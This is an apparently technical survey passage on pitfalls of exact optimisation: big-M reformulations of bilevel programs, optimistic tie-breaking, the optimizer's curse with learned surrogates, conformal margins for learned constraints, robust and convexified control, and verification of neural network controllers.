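Valid constants don't guarantee that the MILP will solve quickly. In preliminary tests by Brown and colleagues, the MILP with these constants performed worse than software made for bilevel programs, so they used that software in their experiments.

### When the agent is indifferent

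The single-level program also assumes that the agent breaks ties in the designer's favor. Its solver chooses the agent's variables along with the designer's, so if several responses are equally good for the agent, the solver picks the one that is best for the designer. Researchers call this the optimistic version of the problem. In the pessimistic version, the agent picks whichever of those responses is worst for the designer.

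In the grid example, the designer's optimum is x = 1. Both routes then give the agent 3, and in the solver's solution the agent takes the designer's route, which gives the designer 1. If the agent breaks the tie the other way, the designer gets 0. With any smaller x, the agent strictly prefers the other route and the designer also gets 0. The designer can therefore expect 1 in the optimistic version and 0 in the pessimistic one, but the solver returns only the optimistic value.

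Ties like this are common in exact solutions, because adding more reward than the minimum needed to make the agent indifferent doesn't improve the objective. A well-known remedy is to add a little more reward. For example, a budget of 1.5 allows x = 1.1, which makes the designer's route strictly better for the agent, but a budget of exactly 1 leaves nothing to add. When rewards can be placed in several places, it also isn't obvious which ones to change, and a wrong change can make the agent prefer the bad response.

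Wu and colleagues turn the remedy into an algorithm with two steps:

1. Solve the usual MILP to find the designer's best payoff.
2. Among all rewards that achieve this payoff, find the one with the largest margin c, so that the agent's response stays optimal even if the rewards change by a total of up to c.

Testing the response with each single reward raised by c and then lowered by c is enough, and each test adds a set of optimality conditions. In the grid with a budget of 1.5, the second step chooses x = 1.5 with a margin of 0.5. A solution with a positive margin exists exactly when the designer can reach the best payoff without using up the budget. The margin also protects against an agent who values the placed rewards slightly differently than the designer thinks.

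Wu and colleagues tested the method on two grids and on a model of a computer network under attack, each with a budget of 4. The defender places decoy rewards and gains when the attacker reaches one. The last two columns show the defender's payoff when the attacker chooses, among options it values almost equally, the one that is worst for the defender.

| Task | Payoff the solver reports | Worst case, usual solution | Worst case, largest margin |
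|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 grid | 0.433 | 0.398 | 0.433 |
| 10 × 10 grid | 0.495 | 0.494 | 0.495 |
| network attack | 0.655 | 0.248 | 0.655 |

In the network, the usual solution places 1.218 on one decoy and nothing on the other. The robust solution uses the whole budget, placing 2.667 on one decoy and 1.333 on the other. On the 10 × 10 grid, the usual solution is sometimes robust by luck.

The difference grows if the attacker is slightly careless. On the 6 × 6 grid, an attacker who accepts a loss of up to 0.001 can reduce the usual solution's payoff to 0.107, compared with 0.379 for the robust one. The robust solution takes more computing time. The search for the largest margin took 10 to 20 rounds, and a single round on the 6 × 6 grid took between 0.2 and 354 seconds.

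The guarantee against ties assumes that the designer benefits only when the agent visits a cell where rewards can be placed. If the designer instead wants the agent to pass through some other cell on its way to the reward, two routes can remain equally good for the agent however large the reward is. Wu and colleagues extend the method to such goals, but it is an open question when a robust solution exists for them. They also don't state their big-M constants in the main text, so a reader can't tell from that text whether the reported payoffs are the true optima.

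Ties between the agent's optimal responses are harmless when the designer and the agent have the same objective. In Brown and colleagues' fleet problem, the designer cares only about the lowest operating cost, which is the same for every optimal way of running the fleet.

### Conversions that need no guessed constant

Some solvers can enforce the "one of these is zero" conditions directly. The blog Yet Another Math Programming Consultant (2020) lists three options for linear bilevel programs:

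- Indicator constraints can replace the big-M constraints, as in other MILPs.
- A special ordered set of type 1 (SOS1) is a list of variables of which at most one may be non-zero. The modeller puts the two quantities in one set, and the solver branches on which of them is zero.
- A global solver for quadratic problems can work with the products themselves, though it sometimes needs reasonable bounds on the variables.

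Kleinert and colleagues also recommend specialised branch-and-bound methods that avoid big-M constants.

Another route replaces all the products with a single equation, based on strong duality. This is the theorem that a linear program and its dual have the same optimal value. For the grid example, the equation is

v = (2 + x)·p + 3q.

Since v is at least as large as the value of either route, the equation can hold only if the agent chooses optimally. The equation isn't linear, because it contains the product x·p. If x is a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to install a decoy, a modeller can replace the product with linear constraints, but these need an upper bound on p. Ketkov and Prokopyev prove that checking the answer is just as hard when the modeller has guessed that bound.

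For Markov decision processes, the discount factor provides the bound. *Deliberate Practice* (Vats, Harithas and colleagues, 2026) uses this to decide how a robot should divide limited practice time among its skills. Suppose three skills each succeed 10% of the time, and each round of practice adds 10 percentage points. The first skill alone earns a reward of 1, and the other two in sequence earn 4. With 20 rounds, a greedy method always practises the first skill because this raises the expected reward the most per round. It ends with a reward of 1. The exact solution gives nine rounds to each of the other two skills and earns 4.

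In this problem, the inner and outer levels both maximise the robot's reward, so duality gives a single program without an extra optimality condition. Vats and colleagues prove that its solution is the best division of practice time. The proof takes the predicted rates of improvement as given, but the robot has to estimate them as it practises.

### Re-solving the agent's problem

Whatever conversion a modeller uses, they can easily test the answer by fixing the reported reward and solving the agent's problem separately. If the agent can do better than the reported response, the answer is wrong. This test catches the error caused by a huge constant, because at x = 2 the agent needs only y = 100, not the reported 199.998.

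A second run can reveal ties by minimising the designer's payoff while keeping the agent's payoff within a tiny amount of its optimum. Wu and colleagues used this test to obtain the worst cases in the table above. Without the small allowance, rounding can make the problem infeasible.

Neither run detects a constant that is too small. With the limit of 50, the solver returns x = 1 and y = 0, and an agent facing x = 1 chooses y = 0. The test confirms that the response is right for this x, but the error is that the solver left out other values of x.

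The modeller can look for such an error by solving the agent's problem for other choices the designer could make. Trying x = 2 gives a total of 102, which refutes the reported optimum of 1. In a problem with many rewards, however, a search may miss the better choices, so finding none doesn't prove that the reported optimum is correct.

A proof needs an upper bound that doesn't depend on the constants. We can look for one by dropping the requirement that the agent optimises. In this relaxation, the designer controls both players. For the grid, the relaxation's optimum is 1, so no reward can beat the reported payoff. For Pineda and Morales's example, nothing in the relaxation limits y, so it gives no bound.

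### How many published results are affected

Pineda and Morales list 11 papers on power systems that used the trial-and-error check, covering subjects such as grid security, investment in wind power and bidding in electricity markets. They say they have seen the same problem in larger models, but they didn't re-solve any of the published models. Nobody appears to have done it since, so the share of published results that are wrong is unknown.

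The risk also appears in benchmark problems, not just constructed examples. Across 698 linear bilevel problems, the optimum was wrong or unconfirmed in 21% of cases with a constant of 10,000, 7% with 100,000 and 4% with 1,000,000. The comparison used SOS1 constraints, which don't depend on a guessed constant, and a very tight integrality tolerance to limit errors from binary variables that are only nearly 0 or 1. The smallest constant was also the fastest on problems solved with all three, which gives modellers a reason to choose it.

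## Maximising a learned model exactly

When nobody has a formula for a reward, cost or transition function, an engineer can train a neural network on examples and optimise over this learned substitute, called a surrogate. If the network uses ReLUs, the engineer can encode it as a MILP with the weights fixed and the inputs as decision variables. A solver can then find the global optimum and prove that no other input gets a better prediction. Whether the chosen input is good in reality depends on the network's error at that input, and optimisation favours inputs that the network predicts to be better than they are.

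HD-MILP-Plan, from *Scalable Planning with Deep Neural Network Learned Transition Models* (2019), works this way, using a network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. The program contains one copy of the network per time step, each copy's output feeds into the next, and the solver chooses all the actions together. A ten-step plan with a 100-ReLU network can therefore need 1,000 binary variables. After each action, the planner observes the real state and solves again for the remaining steps.

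### Why the winner disappoints

Suppose 1,000 options are all worth 0, and an unbiased model scores each with an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The solver returns the option with the highest score, which averages about 3.2 even though the option is worth 0. The average overestimate would be about 1.5 with ten options and about 4.9 with a million. Statisticians call this overestimation the optimizer's curse or the winner's curse.

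If the options differ in value, part of the winner's lead is real. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the average overstatement:

(1 − h²)·σ·κ.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores, κ is 3.2 for 1,000 options, and h² is the share of the scores' variance that comes from real differences between options. If real values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, then σ is about 1.4 and h² is one half. The option with the highest score scores about 4.6 above average, and half of that lead is real. Its predicted value is therefore too high, but searching more options still finds a better option.

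More search can make the real result worse when the model is least accurate on poor options. Suppose 900 familiar options are worth 10 each, and the model's estimates of their value have errors with a standard deviation of 1. Another 100 options, unlike anything in the training data, are worth 5 each, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 5.

| Search | Picks an unfamiliar option | Average predicted value | Average real value |
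|---|---|---|---|
| best of 10 random options | 10% of the time | about 12 | 9.5 |
| best of all 1,000 | 99% of the time | about 17.5 | 5.0 |

An exact optimum of a learned model is trustworthy if the model's error is bounded throughout the region searched. If the prediction is never off by more than ε there, the chosen option's real value is at most 2ε below the true optimum, because the model can overestimate the chosen option by up to ε and underestimate the best one by up to ε. A low average error on test data doesn't provide such a bound.

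### Planning with learned dynamics

*CriticJEPA* (2026) measures how longer search affects a planner that uses gradient steps to reduce the predicted distance to a goal. In the first ten steps, the real distance after executing the plan fell from 25.3 to 23.0. After 90 steps it was 23.4, although the predicted distance had kept falling. The model's optimism, the amount by which it understated the real distance, nearly doubled from 8.6 to 16.7. A step can therefore lower the predicted distance by reducing the real distance or by increasing the optimism.

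In *When More Planning Hurts* (2026), a planner that made four updates chose a plan with a predicted cost of 19.7 and completed its task. With eight or twelve updates, it found a plan with a lower predicted cost of 10.3 but failed. Such a reversal occurred in only one of eight scenes.

Other planners show little sign of the problem. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compares a gradient-based optimiser with random sampling. All the planners overestimated their returns by about 2, and the paper reports no evidence that its combined planner exploited the model more than sampling did. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports small prediction errors on a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum, probably because the planner looks only a few steps ahead and replans after each step. Weak search can also be the main problem. In *IMWM* (2026), replacing the learned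 dynamics with the real ones barely improved the planner, because it still didn't find good plans.

None of these planners proves that its plan is globally optimal, so their results show what happens as search improves but not how an exact solver would perform on the same tasks.

### Learned constraints

An error in a learned constraint can make the chosen decision unusable. The optimal decision usually lies at the limit of what the constraint allows, where even a small error is enough to violate the real requirement.

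In *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees*, Ovalle, Biegler and colleagues (2025) tested this on a chemical reactor that must produce at least 50 units. They trained several kinds of model on 1,000 simulated operating points and used Gurobi to find the cheapest setting under each of 100 sets of costs. They wanted at least 90% of these settings to meet the real requirement, but no single model achieved that without a safety margin.

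Their remedy is conformal prediction, which sets the margin from the model's errors on data held back from training. A 90% margin covers the error for about 90% of new random inputs. With this margin, the optimised settings also reached the 90% target. However, the guarantee assumes that the margin covers the error as reliably for inputs the solver accepts as for other inputs that meet the real requirement.

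*Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* (Thind, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which a safety margin covers most random points but fails at the solver's decision. Two variables, u and v, lie between 0 and 1 and must satisfy u + v ≤ 1. The surrogate leaves out u and requires only v ≤ 1, so its error is u. A margin of 0.9 covers the error at 90% of random points and tightens the surrogate's constraint to v ≤ 0.1. If the objective rewards large values of both variables, the solver returns u = 1 and v = 0.1. Their sum is 1.1, so the decision violates the requirement every time.

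Thind and colleagues then measured the effect on a reactor, a chemical plant and a water network, using a solver that searches from several starting points. Without a margin, 37% to 51% of the returned decisions violated the real constraint. With a 90% margin, 35% to 49% still did, although the margin covered 89% to 94% of random inputs.

In another test on the reactor and the plant, the margin covered as few as 17% of the decisions the solver returned. Random points equally close to the constraint's boundary were covered more often in almost every run, so closeness to the boundary doesn't explain the low coverage. When Thind and colleagues added a penalty that pulled the solver away from the boundary, coverage rose to 100% in 28 of 30 runs.

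### Learned rewards and objectives

A surrogate can also predict the quantity being maximised. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated the assignment of 1,000 refugees to 43 places. A model trained on 33,000 earlier cases predicted each person's chance of finding work in each place, and an integer program chose the assignment with the highest predicted employment. They built the simulation so that no assignment could beat any other. One type of model nevertheless predicted gains of around 60%, and two others predicted smaller gains.

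A model can be accurate and well calibrated on average and still overrate some assignments, which an optimiser will tend to select. Evaluating the chosen assignment with a second model trained on separate data removes the effect of random noise, but not of errors that both models share. If both are too simple in the same way, they overrate the same assignments. Bastani and colleagues found 55 papers in one management journal that reported gains from such decisions, 53 of which estimated the gains with a predictive model. The simulation shows that this method would report gains whether or not they were real, but it doesn't show that the real gains were zero.

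Learned rewards in planning can fail when the planner reaches states unlike the training data. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) compares a learned cost with a simple linear one. With an accurate dynamics model, planning with the learned cost worked best, reaching 98% of goals. With a model whose one-step error was about 3.5 times larger, it reached 34%, while planning with the linear cost reached 70%.

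### What the defences cost

The simplest defence is to keep the solver near the training data. A box limits each input to a range around the training values. A convex hull is stricter. It allows only weighted averages of training inputs, and it adds one variable per data point to the program. Both can still contain regions with no data, such as the middle of a ring of points, and both can exclude good decisions that nobody has tried.

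Ensembles use several models trained on different samples of the data, and the program may require 90% of them to accept a decision. This helps when the models err in different places, but not when they share an error. The program must also include a separate copy of the network's constraints for every model. In Ovalle and colleagues' reactor tests, solving with their margin was roughly 100 times faster than solving with ensembles of up to 50 networks.

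A pessimistic estimate subtracts a multiple of the model's uncertainty from each predicted reward. In the example with 900 familiar options, subtracting two standard deviations lowers the best familiar score from about 13.2 to 11.2 and the best unfamiliar one from about 17.5 to 7.5. The solver then usually picks a familiar option. This works only if the uncertainty estimate is reliable, and it penalises unfamiliar options that really are better.

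Thind and colleagues compared such defences at an equal loss in objective value. The table shows how often the returned decision violated the real constraint.

| Defence | Reactor | Plant | Water network |
|---|---|---|---|
| conformal margin, wider where the model is uncertain | 33% | 34% | 44% |
| ensemble | 27% | 20% | 7% |
| box around the training data | 28% | 26% | 20% |
| larger constant margin | 26% | 20% | 22% |
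| margin fitted to errors at returned decisions | 7% | 8% | 10% |

The table omits the convex hull because it lost too much objective value for a fair comparison. On the reactor and the plant, even the setting that lost the least gave up 1.03 to 4.77 times as much as the methods shown. Raising the conformal coverage from 90% to 99% protected the returned decisions for one type of surrogate but made their objective values 20% to 26% worse. Coverage still fell short for the other type.

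### Checking the optimum on the real system

The best-performing margin in the table uses real measurements at the decisions the solver returned. To certify a margin, Thind and colleagues solve 300 new problems and count how many decisions violate the real constraint. They accept the margin if at most 19 do, which supports the claim that the violation rate is at most 12%. On fresh problems, none of the 22 accepted margins they rechecked had a violation rate above 5%, while the eight rejected margins had rates of 13% to 20%. Choosing and certifying one margin took 1,800 simulator runs. The certificate applies only to the same solver and to problems drawn from the same distribution.

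An engineer who can check every decision can let the surrogate propose candidates and accept only those that improve the real objective. Bian and Xie (2026), in *Why and When Neural Networks Improve Local Approximation in Optimization*, tested this on 117 problems. The base method solved 67 to high accuracy. It solved 84 when a network proposed extra candidates, but only 65 when the network's gradient replaced the measured one. A stronger base method solved 88 alone and 86 with the network, so the network helped only the weaker method.

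Trust-region methods also check the model against the real objective to decide how far to rely on it. The solver optimises the model within a small radius of the current point, and the method then measures the real objective at the solution. If the model predicted an improvement of 10 and the actual improvement is 1, the method rejects the step or shrinks the radius.

These checks can require a lot of computation. In Yang, Xia and colleagues' *WingBench* (2026), a benchmark for aircraft wing design, the surrogate scores a wing in about a second, whereas a detailed flow simulation takes about 30 processor-core hours. In one run, a wing with a predicted lift-to-drag ratio of 18.30 achieved 16.04 in the simulation. The next wing was predicted to reach 19.08 but achieved only 15.74. About 60% of all simulation requests returned no score, often because the software couldn't build a valid mesh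 around an unusual shape. The surrogate had learned only from successful simulations, so it often gave such designs high scores.

Retraining the model on the new measurements corrects the errors that the search has found, but the next search may find others. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) reports that such retraining reduces the exploitation of model errors without eliminating it.

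### A reformulation that is exact only on a condition

Even if a surrogate is perfectly accurate, a reformulation can let the solver exploit an error that the network doesn't have. This can happen with input-convex networks, whose weights after the first layer are non-negative. An engineer can encode these networks without binary variables, but the encoding enforces y ≥ f(x) instead of y = f(x). This is harmless if nothing in the program benefits from a larger y.

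Suppose a pump runs at a speed x between 0 and 2, and the network predicts a flow of f(x) = max(0, x − 1).

| Task | Answer with y = f(x) | Answer with y ≥ f(x) |
|---|---|---|
| run as fast as possible with a flow of at most 0.5 | x = 1.5 | x = 1.5 |
| run as slowly as possible with a flow of at least 0.5 | x = 1.5 | x = 0 |

For the second task, the solver sets y to 0.5 with the pump off. This satisfies y ≥ f(0) = 0, so the solver reports a proved optimum in which the pump delivers the required flow while switched off.

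Liu and colleagues detect this by running the network on the returned x and comparing its output with y. Here the network gives 0 instead of 0.5. Their algorithm then splits the input range in the middle, at x = 1, and in each half adds an upper limit on y, the straight line between the network's outputs at the two ends. Between 0 and 1, the network gives 0 at both ends, so the limit is y ≤ 0 and no solution remains. Between 1 and 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, so the limit is y ≤ x − 1, which gives the correct answer, x = 1.5.

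Computing the upper limit for n inputs requires evaluating the network at 2ⁿ corners, which is more than 33 million for 25 inputs. It is therefore better to set up the problem so that the condition holds from the start. The condition held in Liu and colleagues' food-aid program with 25 foods, which requires the basket's palatability to be at least 0.5. A preliminary test suggested that palatability is a roughly concave (downward-curving) function of the amounts of food. Input-convex networks can represent only functions that curve upwards, so Liu and colleagues trained the network to predict the negative of palatability. This output must be at most −0.5, and a larger y only makes that harder to meet. The resulting program took about 0.04 seconds to solve. With an ordinary network of the same size (three layers of 50 neurons), Gurobi hadn't finished after an hour.

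### Finding a reward model's flaws before using it

An exact solver's tendency to land on model errors is useful when an engineer wants to find them. Suppose a robot will choose plans by maximising the output of a learned reward network. Before using the network, the engineer can run the solver to find the highest reward it gives to any plan that ends in a collision.

If the best collision-free plan scores 5 and the best plan with a collision scores 8, the solver has found a serious flaw in the learned reward. The engineer can add the plan with the collision to the training data with a low reward, retrain the network and solve again. If no plan with a collision scores above 3, even a perfect optimiser of this reward would choose the safe plan. Unlike a gradient search, the solver can prove this, and it can stop once its upper bound for plans with a collision falls below 5.

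Exact optimisation is more reliable for testing a network than for choosing a plan, because the test is about the network itself and doesn't use it as a substitute for something unknown. The engineer still needs a correct formula for which plans end in a collision. If a learned dynamics model supplies that formula, the proof holds only for the collisions the model predicts. The test also misses harms nobody thought to describe, and every retrained network needs a new proof. Exact solvers can handle only fairly small networks, which rules out reward models built on large language models.

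## Simplified dynamics and uncertainty in robust control

A planner that optimises its actions using a learned model relies on a single prediction of what each action will do, whereas robust control considers many possible models. The engineer defines an uncertainty set of models that covers everything that could vary, such as wind, friction or sensor error, and looks for actions that meet the requirements under every model in the set. Those actions are guaranteed to meet the requirements if the real system belongs to the set, but may not if it doesn't. Making the set too large leads to more cautious actions than necessary.

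### From infinitely many disturbances to a few constraints

Suppose a drone flies for x₁ seconds over a lake and x₂ seconds over a field. The wind pushes it sideways at w₁ metres per second over the lake and w₂ over the field. Each speed lies between 0 and 2, and together they are at most 3. The drone may drift by at most 15 metres, so the plan must satisfy

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ ≤ 15 for every allowed w₁ and w₂.

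This amounts to infinitely many constraints, one for each possible wind. *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* (2015) shows how to replace them with a finite number. The modeller writes the left side as a worst case, which is a small linear program, and replaces that program with its dual. For the drone, the result is

2λ₁ + 2λ₂ + 3λ₃ ≤ 15, λ₁ + λ₃ ≥ x₁, λ₂ + λ₃ ≥ x₂, λ₁, λ₂, λ₃ ≥ 0.

There is one λ for each upper limit on the wind. If some values of λ satisfy these constraints, then for every allowed wind

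w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ ≤ λ₁w₁ + λ₂w₂ + λ₃(w₁ + w₂) ≤ 2λ₁ + 2λ₂ + 3λ₃ ≤ 15.

For the plan x₁ = 5, x₂ = 3, setting λ to 2, 0 and 3 gives an upper bound of 13 metres, which is the true worst case and occurs at w₁ = 2, w₂ = 1. Setting λ to 5, 3 and 0 gives 16, which is too high to show that the plan is safe. A poor choice of λ can fail to confirm a safe plan, but no choice can make an unsafe plan look safe. By strong duality, every safe plan has some λ that proves it safe, so the reformulation is equivalent to the original problem. Unlike the multipliers in bilevel programs, λ needs no guessed upper limits, because the constraints contain no products.

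*Automated Reformulation of Robust Optimization via Memory-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) gives the general form. If the disturbance ζ can be anything that satisfies Fζ ≤ g, the requirement (ā + ζ)ᵀx ≤ b becomes

āᵀx + gᵀλ ≤ b, Fᵀλ = x, λ ≥ 0.

*Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* (2020) notes that robust problems can be intractable even when the uncertainty set is closed and convex. The engineer can then solve the problem for a few disturbances, search for the disturbance under which the solution most violates the constraints, add it and solve again. If the search misses a harmful disturbance, the final plan has no guarantee against it.

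### Policies that react to the disturbance

A controller can often observe a disturbance w before it responds. The best response may be a complicated function of w, so engineers commonly consider only affine policies, u = a + kw. If the constraints are linear in w, they remain linear after this substitution, and duality still applies.

Considering only affine policies restricts the controller's options but leaves the set of disturbances unchanged. Any affine policy that the solver finds is therefore safe, though a better policy may exist. Suppose a gust w lies between −1 and 1, and the controller must supply power of at least |w|. The best policy supplies exactly |w|, which averages 0.5 if all gusts are equally likely. An affine policy must supply at least 1 at both ends of the range, so its average is at least 1, or at least twice as much power. If the average power may not exceed 0.8, the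 solver returns INFEASIBLE, although a safe policy within that limit exists.

### A worst case chosen separately in each state

In a robust Markov decision process, the transition probabilities are uncertain, and the planner maximises the reward under the worst allowed probabilities. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proves that finding the worst case for a general convex uncertainty set is NP-hard, even when the policy is fixed.

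The usual remedy is to assume that the set is rectangular, which means that the probabilities allowed in one state don't depend on the probabilities in the other states. An imagined opponent can then choose the worst case separately in each state. This makes the opponent's problem an ordinary Markov decision process, which standard algorithms solve efficiently.

If the uncertainties in different states are linked, treating them as independent, as a rectangular model does, enlarges the uncertainty set. Suppose a robot passes once through each of two states and earns 1 for every success. Its success probability is p in the first state and 1 − p in the second, perhaps because a slope helps it one way and hinders it the other. The engineer knows only that p lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The expected total is p + (1 − p) = 1 for every p. The rectangular model also allows a success probability of 0.4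 in both states, so its worst case is 0.8.

The reported value of 0.8 is pessimistic but safe, because the rectangular set contains every linked pair. It can still lead to a worse decision. If another route earned 0.9 for certain, a robot planning with the rectangular model would take it and give up 0.1.

The first efficient methods, which *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) credits to Iyengar and to Nilim and El Ghaoui in 2005, let the opponent choose separately for each action as well. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that this can make policies overly conservative. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) studied a weaker assumption that keeps the actions within a state linked. Suppose one button succeeds with probability p and another with probability 1 − p, with the same range for p. If the opponent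 chooses p separately for each button, the planner can count on a success probability of only 0.4. If the buttons stay linked, picking one with equal probability succeeds with probability 0.5 for every p.

Sometimes the rectangular model gives the true worst case. If the success probability were p in both of the robot's states, the true worst case would also be 0.4 twice, for a total of 0.8. Grand-Clément proves a general version of this for models in which every transition is a fixed mixture of a few independently uncertain distributions. The result requires that the reward for an action doesn't depend on the next state. Without that condition, finding the worst case for such models can be NP-hard again.

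### Fitting the set to data

Engineers often build the uncertainty set around an estimate from data. Grand-Clément shows that the worst-case guarantee then holds with at least the probability that the set contains the true model. That probability can be low when there is too little data.

Suppose an engineer estimates a success probability from trials and allows an error of 0.1 in either direction. If the true probability is 0.5, the interval contains it about 66% of the time after 10 trials and about 96% after 100, although the solver's output looks the same in both cases. In a model with 50 such states, each with its own 100 trials, all 50 intervals are right only about 17% of the time. The solver's guarantee may still hold when some intervals are wrong, for example because the real system is more reliable than the intervals allow.

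### Linearised dynamics

Engineers also simplify the equations of motion. In suitable units, gravity pulls a hanging pendulum back with an acceleration of sin x at an angle of x radians. Many models replace sin x with x to make the equation linear. The difference is 0.02 at x = 0.5 but 0.16 at x = 1. Since x is larger than sin x, the linear model overestimates the pull and predicts that the swing will stop too early.

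| Model | Largest angle at starting speed 0.5 | Largest angle at starting speed 1 |
|---|---|---|
| real pendulum | 0.505 | 1.047 |
| x in place of sin x | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| x with the error as a disturbance | at most 0.528 | no bound |

An engineer who uses the linear model can "prove" that a pendulum with a starting speed of 1 never swings past 1.02, but the real pendulum does.

The last row replaces sin x with x − d, where d is an unknown disturbance, and this restores the guarantee. As long as the angle stays between 0 and 0.55, d lies between 0 and about 0.027. At a starting speed of 0.5, no disturbance in this range pushes the first swing past 0.528. The pendulum therefore stays in the range for which the engineer calculated the error, so the bound is valid.

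The new model is less precise, so it can't be used to prove that the angle stays below 0.52, although it does. At a starting speed of 1, the method fails altogether, because each wider range of angles increases the error enough to push the possible swing beyond that range. Splitting the range would reduce the error but take more computation.

### Between the sampling times

Planners usually check constraints only at selected times. A drone that flies at 10 metres per second can pass through a wall between two checks one second apart. A margin can prevent this. The drone is always within half a second of a check, so if it is more than 5 metres from the wall at every check, it can't hit the wall in between.

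*Successive Convexification for Trajectory Optimization with Continuous-Time Constraint Satisfaction* (Elango, Luo and colleagues, 2024) compares plans that meet the constraints only at the sampling times with plans that meet them at all times.

| Task | Cost with constraints at sampling times | Cost with constraints throughout |
|---|---|---|
| flight around fixed obstacles | 5.06 | 47.91 |
| landing a rocket that can tilt | 170.1 kg | 180.5 kg |
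| landing a rocket modelled as a point | 351 kg | 352.4 kg |

All three plans computed with less frequent constraint checks violate constraints between samples. In the obstacle task, for example, the acceleration falls below its required minimum. Checking less often relaxes the problem, so the reported optimum looks better. Similarly, in *Six-Degree-of-Freedom Aircraft Landing Trajectory Planning with Runway Alignment* (2024), a planned landing met the aircraft's roll limit at every sampling time but violated it severely in between.

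Elango and colleagues add up the constraint violation over time and require the total to stay below a small tolerance. In their obstacle test, a tolerance of about 0.0001 kept violations below 1%. The method planned the tilting rocket's landing in about 43 milliseconds. For nonconvex tasks like this one, the engineer gets a plan that respects its limits between samples, but no guarantee that the plan is globally optimal.

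### When a relaxation is exact for a rocket landing

A landing rocket's engine has a minimum thrust below which it shuts down. If u is the thrust vector, its size must satisfy ρ_min ≤ |u| ≤ ρ_max. This set is a hollow ball, and the hole makes the problem nonconvex and therefore hard to solve globally. Lossless convexification, which Açıkmeşe and Ploen introduced for Mars landings in 2005, fills the hole by adding a variable σ:

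|u| ≤ σ, ρ_min ≤ σ ≤ ρ_max.

The objective calculates fuel use from σ, not |u|. If the minimum thrust is 2, the relaxed problem allows a thrust of 1 but counts the fuel for a thrust of 2. Under certain conditions, the optimal plan has |u| = σ except perhaps at isolated instants, so it also solves the original problem. *Convex Optimization for Trajectory Generation* (2021) lists the conditions. One fails if the planet's rotation axis is vertical at the landing site, as it is at a pole.

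The proof treats time as continuous, but a solver works with a finite number of time steps. *Revisiting Lossless Convexification* (Luo, Echigo and Açıkmeşe, 2024) gives examples in which the solver's plan breaks the thrust limit at one, several or all of the steps. It proves that, after an arbitrarily small change to the dynamics, a plan with n state variables breaks the limit at no more than n − 1 steps. With three position and three velocity coordinates, that is at most five steps.

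This bound doesn't apply when the flight time is so long that the optimal relaxed plan stays below the minimum thrust throughout. In that case, Luo and colleagues let the rocket use any permitted thrust for a while and search for the time at which to switch to the optimised plan. An engineer can also check whether |u| is within the limits at every step. If it is, the relaxed optimum is also an optimum of the original problem with the same time steps.

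The method has worked in flight. *Sequential Convex Programming for 6-DoF Powered Descent Guidance* (2025) cites flight tests of trajectories from G-FOLD, a landing algorithm based on the method. It also cites two flights in 2012 in which the Xombie test rocket diverted by 500 and 750 metres. But the method is best suited to a vacuum or thin air. According to *Condensed PIPG Sequential Convex Optimization for Reusable-Rocket Powered Landing with Strong Aerodynamics* (2026), aerodynamic forces on a rocket descending through the atmosphere can be comparable to its thrust. These forces depend on the rocket's orientation, so the equations no longer have the form the method requires.

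### Neural network controllers in closed loop

When a neural network controls a machine, each output changes the machine's state and therefore the network's next input. A verifier has to follow this loop from every state in a starting box, and its errors can grow at every step. Most tools compute a set that contains every state the machine can reach. For example, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach describe the motion with a polynomial plus an interval that bounds the polynomial's error, which is the same remedy as for the pendulum.

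In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) tested four such tools on 12 benchmarks, some with several properties or controllers. The controllers have at most a thousand neurons, and the properties cover at most 40 seconds. A guarantee without a time limit needs another kind of proof, such as a Lyapunov function.

| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
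| CORA | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| immrax | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The totals differ because the tools attempted different instances. One of CORA's proofs, for a cart that balances a pole, covers a starting range only 40% as wide as required in each dimension. No tool proved the spacecraft docking property as specified, although simulations suggest that it holds. JuliaReach proved it only after halving the range of starting speeds.

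Proofs can require splitting the starting states into many smaller sets. CROWN-Reach divided a quadrotor's starting states into 1,024 boxes and took almost an hour to prove a property that CORA proved in 33 seconds. The controller's training also affects verification time. CORA took 412 seconds to verify an ordinary navigation controller but 2.3 seconds to verify one trained to tolerate uncertain inputs.

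The aircraft benchmark shows how a simplification can produce a false "safe" verdict. A network advises a pilot to climb or descend, and the pilot can follow most advice with any of three accelerations. The property must hold for all of them. Some tools can't track every combination, so the rules allow them to assume either the middle acceleration or the worst one, which brings the aircraft closest together. For an aircraft that starts by descending at 22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved safety with the middle acceleration and found a violation with the worst one. JuliaReach used only the middle acceleration and reported the property as verified. Assuming the worst acceleration at each step still checks only one sequence of choices, and another sequence could lead the network to give different advice.

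In the pendulum benchmark, simplifying the controller's timing could make the system look either safer or less safe, and the direction is not predictable. Three tools proved that the system meets its specification when the controller updates every 0.05 seconds, but immrax, which assumes continuous updates, found a violation. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) had already traced conflicting results on this benchmark and on a spacecraft-style attitude controller to that assumption. For the attitude controller, the 2026 report lists immrax's result as a refutation in its table but describes a successful proof in its text.

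### A verified car in a real hallway

Few studies test a verified controller on hardware. In *Case Study* (2019), Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues trained networks to steer a small racing car around a corner using LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. They used the verifier Verisig to try to prove that the car would stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds. To make this feasible, they gave the networks 21 of the sensor's 1,081 beams and left sideways slip out of the model of the car. They saw little loss of accuracy from ignoring slip.

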